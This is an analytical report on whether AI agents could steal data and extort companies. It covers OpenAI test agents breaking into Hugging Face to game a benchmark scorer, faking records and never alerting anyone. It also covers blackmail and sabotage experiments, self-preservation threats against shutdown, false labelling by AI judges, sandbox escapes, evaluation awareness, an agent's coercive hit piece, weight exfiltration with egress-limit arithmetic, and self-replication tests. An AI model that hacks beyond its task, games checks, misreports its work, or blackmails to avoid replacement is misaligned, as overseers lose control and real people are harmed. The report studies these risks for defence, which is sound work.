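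Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Of these, 7,677, or 44%, took place on Saturday 11 July (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*). Most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, said the agents only ever simulated destructive commands to the company's cloud systems (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

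The agents downloaded four private code repositories and several private benchmark files, one of which was 731 MB. They also collected credentials for internal services, including the staff messaging system. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. It found no sign that they had accessed other customers' models or datasets.

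One agent packed private test files into a 16 MB archive and uploaded it to a public dataset page on Hugging Face's own site. Anyone could have seen that the files were there, though outsiders could not have read them. Agents also kept stolen credentials and other material in a storage account that belonged to a user of another company. A defender could have found traces of both forms of staging.

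The agents made no demands of Hugging Face, and neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has reported a ransom note or a threat.

### Why the agents wanted the data

The agents broke into Hugging Face to pass their test. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Its full report in August likewise describes agents looking for solutions online instead of working them out. Hugging Face also believed the agents had come to steal the answers.

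Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hardly needed the answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, the agents believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and reject any they had not earned. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

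The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated and received full marks without the theft, by submitting the flags they already had.

To compare the two motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. Their account is still probably better than Hugging Face's, because they had the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face had to infer a motive from the agents' actions.

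Both accounts point to the difficulty of the test. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. Agents that could not succeed honestly but could keep trying for days had plenty of opportunity to look for other ways to succeed.

In both accounts, the agents took data that they expected to use themselves, much like the spies and sellers described earlier. Once they had the files, they had no reason to extort Hugging Face.

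### What the agents wrote about breaking the rules

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that only the test's own server was authorised. Another acknowledged the same limit but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few agents held back. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

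Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. None alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it. Companies should not rely on their agents to report one another, at least when the agents run on the same model and are working towards the same goal.

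The agents tried to hide evidence, but almost always from the scorer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain a faked record of a command or its result. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. The agents also tried to get around automated security checks, but seldom wrote about deceiving people. In one of the clearest exceptions, an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description.

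One agent found it could send email from a computer the group had taken over. It considered politely asking the owner of a private dataset for access, but first asked the other agents to consent. One objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. So at least two agents treated contacting a person as unacceptable, even though their group was hacking a company. This single exchange about a polite request is weak evidence of whether a model would threaten someone.

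### The limits of the outside inquiry

OpenAI invited the three investigators, who spent six days on its premises. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour developed in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how much the agents had compromised, or how well the company responded. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack.

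OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their findings.

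The amount of material was a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them.

This uncertainty matters most for findings that something was rare, such as attempts to deceive people, because a biased or careless reader could easily miss examples. The message count is more reliable because it comes mainly from searches for patterns in the text.

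OpenAI has also not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The prompt could show whether its wording encouraged the agents to keep going regardless of the consequences. It probably would not show that OpenAI had requested the attack, since the agents themselves described the attack as out of scope.

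### The warnings OpenAI missed

The agents had been exceeding their limits for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff noticed several times.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access and messages between agents | Training continued |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
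| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new finding | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began investigating |
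| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored | OpenAI linked the two incidents and told Hugging Face |

The first sign came more than six weeks before the break-in. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI began training the more persistent model on 11 June. That model could use the same package service and read the messages that earlier agents had left there.

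The discovery on 5 July was OpenAI's best chance to prevent the theft. By then, the company knew that agents had seized control of an internal system. It fixed the flaws it had found and erased the message board, and it believed the problem was solved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But the research model had trained while the board and the route to the internet were available, and repairing the software did not change what the model had learned. By 8 July, the model's agents had built a new board in a different way.

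Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but more than a week later the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see its significance. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The warnings before the theft showed agents reaching the internet, probing a network and gaining privileges they should not have had. These actions all belong to the access stage of the extortion chain. None of the warnings concerned stolen data, so a security team that waits for signs of data leaving would have had no reason to act on them.

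OpenAI did not learn of the intrusion while it was happening. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's own systems. Some of the agents in that attack ran on a different model and used material that earlier agents had left behind, much as in RAND's tests.

The two companies connected their investigations through the outside storage account. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials in files from that account and asked it to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them during its own response, and that the same account had appeared in its investigation. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was responsible. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and its ability to stop a test.

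### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security logs. Several warnings, taken together, revealed the attack.

The agents first read internal data early on 11 July, and the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction was on the afternoon of 13 July, so the company shut them out after about two and a half days. That was fast compared with Mandiant's cases, where detection alone typically took two weeks. The agents may have been easier to notice than a careful human thief because they made thousands of failed attempts.

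Even so, the agents had already taken the private files. The attack peaked on a Saturday, and a slower weekend response may have given them extra time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack, and finished in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which it ran on its own computers. An extortion victim working against a deadline could run into the same refusals.

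Identifying who was responsible took longer. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but that it did not know which model the system used. If a criminal had claimed responsibility that week and demanded money, the company could have checked any files offered as proof but could not have disproved the claim by naming the real culprit.

### How much of the extortion threat the case supports

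The case shows that AI agents can steal data from a real company without a person choosing the target or directing the break-in. The agents gained access, found the files they were looking for and moved copies out, which completes the first three links of the extortion chain. People created the conditions for the theft by assigning hacking tasks, switching off safeguards and letting the agents run for days.

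Whether to call the agents misaligned depends partly on how one describes their aim. OpenAI had asked them to solve the test, so in a sense they were pursuing a goal it had given them. But OpenAI wanted to measure their skill, and they were trying to get a passing score by any means they could find. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, which is fair, though it does not imply that the agents were hostile to Hugging Face or wanted power over it.

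Punishment is also complicated because no human carried out the theft. Schneier, a security specialist, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under America's main computer-crime law. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988. A reader replied that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness than intent, which would make a prosecution harder.

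The agents began with less access than an ordinary employee has. They had no accounts at Hugging Face and no direct connection to the internet. An office agent with similar aims would not have needed to do most of the hacking. Limited permissions failed to contain the agents on a real company's network, and the Zero Energy tests later suggested that such limits would not contain agents this skilled.

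The incident does not show that an ordinary office agent is likely to steal. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them. They had an unusual combination of impossible tasks, long budgets and missing safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they used the instructions and software of its commercial products. However, OpenAI measured this reduction on the test where it already knew what had gone wrong.

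The low overall percentage also hides how the behaviour spread. Most of the agents never found the message board, but nearly all of those that were on it when the attack began took part. The earlier estimate of a hundred completed thefts in a million tasks treated the tasks as independent. If agents can share what they learn, one break-in can quickly lead to hundreds of others, so a company could go a long time without a theft and then suffer many at once.

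The case does not show that agents would carry out extortion. The agents had private code and credentials for staff messages, which a criminal might have used to pressure the company, but the customer data they opened related to the test, and they never tried to use any of this material for extortion. Agents had copied some rows of private data to public pages, so someone else could have used those rows for extortion, but there is no sign that anyone did.

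## Whether a model would choose to make threats

The OpenAI agents stole from Hugging Face to beat a test and never tried to pressure anyone with what they took. Most of the evidence on whether a model would make a threat on its own initiative comes from simulations in which researchers gave it a secret and a reason to use it. In 2025, several leading models used the secret in most runs. Newer Claude models almost never do, but they often suspect they are being tested, which makes it hard to tell how much they have improved.

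### The 2025 blackmail experiments

Anthropic first reported the behaviour in the system card (a safety document) that it published with its Claude 4 models. Testers let Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

Anthropic then ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, describes a fictional company called Summit Bridge, where the model read and processed all the company's email. Nobody asked the model to threaten anyone, but it learned from the email that an executive named Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In some versions, the model's main goal was to serve American interests, a goal its replacement would not share.

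Anthropic highlighted the blackmail rates of five models, each based on 100 runs. The table also gives the models' results in a more extreme scenario, where the executive is trapped in a dangerously hot server room and the model can cancel the call to emergency services.

| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
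| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes reasoning in which a model acknowledged that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but put its assigned goal first.

In a separate scenario testing corporate espionage, models under threat leaked sensitive information to a competitor. This is data theft without extortion, since a company has little reason to pay for the silence of an agent that has already leaked its secrets. Models from every developer committed blackmail, leaks or similar misconduct in at least some cases.

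### Objections to the experiments

Anthropic designed the scenarios so that the model could reach its goal only by doing harm. It reported that models preferred ethical options when they had them, and that it knew of no cases of this kind of harm in real use. It also acknowledged that its prompts put the important facts next to each other. This may have led the models to use whatever they had been given, a "Chekhov's gun" effect.

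A control in the server-room scenario partly addresses this. Anthropic removed any reason for the model to want the executive dead, and reported results only for models that then cancelled the call in no more than 1% of runs. Those models were evidently not using every tool available to them. But the control did not involve blackmail, and removing the motive also made the story less suggestive.

The more serious limitation is that a blackmail rate applies only inside the scenario. A company would need to know how often its agents end up in a similar position:

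threats per task = chance that a task creates such a situation × chance of a threat in that situation

Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 100,000 put a model in a situation like those in the experiments. A company running a million tasks a year would then have ten such situations a year. It could expect nine or ten threats a year from a model that makes threats in 96% of them, and about one a decade from a model that does so in 1%. The experiments measure these rates, but not how often such situations arise in practice.

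A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the company's blackmail experiments was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a reasonable purpose, but a scenario chosen for its impact on policymakers is unlikely to be typical of office work. The experiments were not meant to measure how often models would make threats in ordinary use.

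Another objection is that the models were only playing a part, and Anthropic's own research gives this some support. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

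The Next Web (2026) replies that the role-play argument does little to separate the AI from the role, because the harm is the same. An executive who receives a blackmail email is indeed no better off if the model was acting out a story. But the explanation still matters for predicting how often agents will make threats. If dramatic scenarios trigger the behaviour, an agent that mostly processes invoices should show it much less often than the experiments suggest.

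Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real. This is evidence against the idea that models blackmail because they recognise a test and think nothing is at stake. The finding is only a correlation, and the model may have had other reasons to behave differently in those runs, but it suggests that the original rates, if anything, underestimate how often a model would blackmail if it believed the scenario was real.

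### Training that reduced the misconduct

Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar scenario with tools and a plot, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI from earlier training text, probably including science fiction.

Researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misconduct across three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

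| Training added | Amount of text, in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More scenarios of that kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

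Training on examples of good behaviour alone achieved little. Examples that included the model's reasons worked much better, and the most efficient training used examples that were nothing like the tests. In those examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model gave careful advice. The quality of that advice was crucial. The misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

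The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories did not target blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Training on near-copies of the test carried over less well to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Training a model this way can remove the blackmail that would have alerted its developer to a problem, while leaving most of the misbehavior in place.

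According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5 had trained on near-copies of the evaluation, so its score is weaker evidence than those of later models. A model that blackmails 3% of the time would still score zero in about one in 20 tests of 100 runs each (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat for rewards, which is closer to what the Hugging Face agents did. They also tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models. The results are good evidence that a developer can train a model not to commit this type of blackmail, but they provide little evidence about models whose developers have not tried.

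### New failures in summer 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up the original experiments with models from six developers and presents four case studies. The researchers wrote new workplace scenarios, used an AI auditor to play the people in them, and refined the scenarios as they searched for failures.

In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a simulated AI laboratory. It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another eight. Only one of the 11 other models interfered secretly, and it did so once.

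Another scenario put an agent on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records for him in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Some models instead acted against the founder. In one run, GPT-5.5 warned his investors after he had told it to stop taking actions.

The third study asked models to label whether another model had followed instructions. Claude models often gave a false label when they approved of a refusal and believed that a true label would train future models not to make it. Claude Mythos Preview did this in 85.6% of calls, but in only 16.7% when the researchers reversed the consequence. This complicates research on misconduct, because AI judges score many of the tests. GPT-5.5, which scored the 20-run scenarios in this study, gave false labels in 11.1% of the same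 calls.

The last scenario came closest to extortion. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and discovered that the company was about to publish a misleading safety claim. Leadership told it to drop the matter. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, found that it could not, then coached a nervous employee to raise the issue with other laboratories. A model in that position could have threatened to go public unless the company corrected the claim. The published cases describe disclosure and persuasion, but no such threat.

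Unauthorised disclosure by the model itself was also rare, occurring in nine of 260 runs (about 3.5%) across 13 models. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because 20 runs per model are too few and they had adjusted the scenarios to particular models. The rates show that a behaviour can recur but are a poor guide to how common it is in ordinary use.

### Low rates from models that suspect a test

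Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Kovacs reports that it was less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests (*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The tests measured whether the model respected limits on its access, which an agent would often have to break to steal data, but they did not involve threats.

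AISI tested a pre-release version of the same model. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes a low rate of misconduct harder to interpret, because the total mixes two kinds of run:

observed rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

Here s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. If s is 96%, an observed misbehavior rate of 3.1% could mean that the model misbehaves 3.1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. The rate would be the same if the model never misbehaved when it suspected a test but did so in about 78% of the remaining runs, since 0.04 × 0.78 ≈ 0.031. The 78% figure is very unlikely to be the true one, because the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests and a model that mentions the possibility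 of a test may not act on it. Still, the 3.1% alone is weak evidence of how often the model would misbehave when it doesn't suspect a test.

Anthropic has also looked for test awareness inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked such awareness to a choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a company deciding how far to trust an agent needs the size of the effect more than the percentage of transcripts.

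Lynch and colleagues report one such estimate for the original blackmail test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, as one might expect from a model trained on near-copies of the test. But 7% is far below Claude Opus 4's 96%, so most of the improvement seems to be real, unless the suppression was very incomplete.

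### Pressure on real people

The best-known coercive act by an AI agent outside an experiment took place in February 2026. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. Willison (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. The post accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

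In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the agent's 1,100-word post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Lynch and colleagues also treat the post as an attempt to coerce him. The agent attacked a named person who had blocked its task, but this was not extortion in the usual sense, because it published the attack immediately and did not offer to keep quiet in return for anything. It later published an apology.

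The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. Most of the operator's messages were a few words long, such as "respond how you want". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says they responded afterwards only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The agent kept running for another six days.

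The operator also shared a file that set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator does not know when some of the more combative lines appeared. Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame, with none of the tricks people normally use to bypass a model's safety training.

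Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was posing as an AI at 5%. He bases the 75% on the speed of the writing and on activity data showing that the agent published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work by day and night. That is good evidence that an agent was running, but the operator could have sent it instructions at any point. The operator is anonymous, and no one has published the agent's full logs. According to 404 Media, a lot of activity on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, came from people posing as AI, which is another reason for caution. Shambaugh's 75% seems reasonable, but it is one person's judgement, and the case is too uncertain to prove that an agent will attack people unprompted.

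Instructions alone cannot be relied on to prevent misconduct by an agent with access to damaging information. The personality file's "only real rule" told the agent, in cruder words, not to be nasty or leak private information, but the agent attacked Shambaugh anyway. In the summer 2026 simulations, agents kept acting after a founder or company leaders had told them to stop. Such instructions may still prevent some misconduct, but these cases cannot show how much.

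During AISI's July 2026 security incident, agents in a hacking test acted against real people, including another software maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

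In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it did not describe the scenario as real, whereas Mythos 5 treated its belief that it was in a simulation as permission to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. This is sensible because a model could also mistake real people for simulated ones in deployment.

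Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the difference. The same uncertainty applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox tests.

### Using a secret and stealing one

In the blackmail experiments, the model came across the affair in email it was supposed to read, and it did not have to search for the secret, copy it or move it out of the company. A model that steals data to threaten someone has to set out to find leverage, work out which data would provide it, obtain a copy, and ideally keep that copy where the company cannot delete it.

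Researchers have tested whether models will use a secret they happen to read, with 100 runs for each of many models. None of the experiments by Anthropic's researchers described above shows a model stealing data on its own initiative to make a threat. The espionage scenario involved a leak, and the Hugging Face agents carried out a real theft, but neither included a demand. Even combined with the 96% blackmail rate, these results don't show that a model would steal data and then use it to make a threat, because the motives were different in each case.

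One of the additional cases Lynch and colleagues describe comes closer. A user wanted a fellow board member, Raj, to vote with her on an executive's pay, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for confidential material about him. Gemini searched her files and found a personnel note about an inquiry into Raj's undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate. The note expressly barred anyone from mentioning it in governance discussions or to Raj. Gemini told her that she now had "immense leverage" and drafted a veiled threat for her to send, explaining that she could deny its meaning.

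In that run, the agent searched for a secret, recognised its value and wrote the threat. The evidence is a single transcript, the user supplied the motive, and nothing left the company. But it is the most relevant result for an employee who wants help with extortion, and the agent did not need to hack anything. An employee like Cameron Curry, who already had the payroll data, would have needed even less help from the agent.

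An agent that threatens to expose a secret it already knows, such as an executive's affair, puts pressure on one person, who may have strong private reasons not to tell the company. Coveware found that about 15% of organisations pay over stolen data, but that is little guide to what a frightened executive would do. The whole episode might consist of a single internal email, with no unusual file access and no data leaving the network, so a defender would have less to notice than in a planned theft.

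## Whether an agent could copy its own weights and gain leverage

An AI agent in an ordinary company cannot copy its own weights, because the company does not have them. The agent's software runs on the company's machines, but the model runs on the developer's servers, which receive each request over the internet and send back text. Most companies therefore don't need to plan for self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control.

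*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the main experiment on the subject, tested whether Claude and GPT models could install a working AI model on a computer they had broken into. The agents had to copy the weights of a different, freely available model because a model accessed over the internet cannot transfer its own.

An office agent could still copy the key that identifies it to the developer's service. Whoever held the key could use the model until the developer cancelled the key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get such a key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks in spring 2026, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of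 the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. If the contractors had, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from running the model.

The exceptions are agents that run on open-weight models on a company's own machines, and agents that work inside AI laboratories.

### Open-weight models on a company's own machines

A company that runs an open-weight model stores the weights on its own computers, and an agent there may be able to copy them. But the copy gives the agent no leverage, because anyone can download the same file. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's public site instead of copying them from its own machine.

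A copy running elsewhere could still do harm, for example by using logins it had taken from the company, but the company could cancel those logins.

Customised weights are different because nobody else has them. Many companies make them by training an open-weight model further on their own records. Rebuilding them is expensive, as Sysdig's estimate showed, but a company has to do so only if an attacker destroys or locks them. An attacker who only copies the weights leaves the original working, so the leverage would have to come from private information inside the file.

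Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. In controlled experiments, a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the open-weight model behind the application it was maintaining, though nobody had told it to train anything. The same model powered future instances of the agent. Irregular found that such training can embed recoverable information in the weights and remove refusals the model had learned. The experiments were not about theft or threats, but they suggest that a company should guard a customised model as carefully as the records it was trained on.

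### How laboratories protect their weights

In an AI laboratory, the agents and the model weights are both on the company's systems, and the weights are very valuable to anyone who takes them. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The third level was meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

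Anthropic has published more about its practices than most developers have. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls introduced with the release of Claude Opus 4, two of which are directly relevant to self-exfiltration.

The first is approval by two people. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An agent that had taken over one employee's account would still lack the physical key and the colleague's consent. The company's earlier plans, kept on its Responsible Scaling Policy web page as part of the policy's history, also included fake model weights as bait for intruders (Anthropic, 2026).

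The second is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. When Anthropic announced the controls, it explained that because model weights are very large files, a low enough limit means a thief needs a long time to move them, and the unusual traffic gives security systems a chance to block the transfer. Anthropic called the 2025 version preliminary and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

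The 2025 standard covered criminals, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, meaning those without access to systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, including anyone who had lasting access to those systems or could request it. Anthropic had widened this exclusion in the same month it activated the standard. Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The exclusion matters for agents because an agent that helps to train or run models could easily need access that would put a human employee in the excluded group. The standard's list of attackers did not mention the company's own models.

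By August 2026, Anthropic was naming its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk alongside ordinary theft (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Starting in April, the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. Blocking by default is much stronger than a limit on transfer speed, because data can leave only by routes that someone has approved. It is not a complete barrier, though. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in July either, and they got out through the package service.

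### The defender's arithmetic

A limit on outbound traffic sets a minimum time for any theft that goes through it:

time to copy = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

Suppose a laboratory's weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 100 gigabytes a day. The table compares the weights with three smaller files.

| File | Size | Time at 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's weights | 1 TB | 10 days |
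| An open-weight model used by Air and colleagues | 119 GB | About 29 hours |
| A benchmark file stolen from Hugging Face | 731 MB | About 11 minutes |
| A 16 MB archive of secrets | 16 MB | About 14 seconds |

A limit that makes copying a terabyte of weights take ten days helps only if someone notices and stops the theft within that time. Hugging Face shut out its intruders after about two and a half days, by which time a thief under this limit would have copied a quarter of the terabyte, which is not enough to run the model. Mandiant's median victim took two weeks to detect an intruder, and a laboratory that slow would have lost the whole file. The limit has to be low enough that copying takes longer than detection and response, with a good margin for error.

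The bottom rows show that outbound limits do little to protect small files. An archive of 16 megabytes, the size of the one that an agent packed with Hugging Face's private test files, passes almost at once under any limit that leaves the network usable. Source code, research plans and staff messages do too. Outbound limits therefore protect a laboratory's weights far better than the material that extortion gangs usually steal.

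### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

Researchers first tested the skills separately. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI released in 2025, covered obtaining computers, getting weights out, setting up a copy and keeping it running. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. They also cite AISI's finding that measured success at self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

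Other early work gave the agent a much easier task. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The agents already had access to the machine that would hold the copy, so the tests didn't measure whether they could have broken into one.

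Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying together. They gave each agent a single prompt to break into a particular server and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The Qwen models, open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's.

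| Model | Refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
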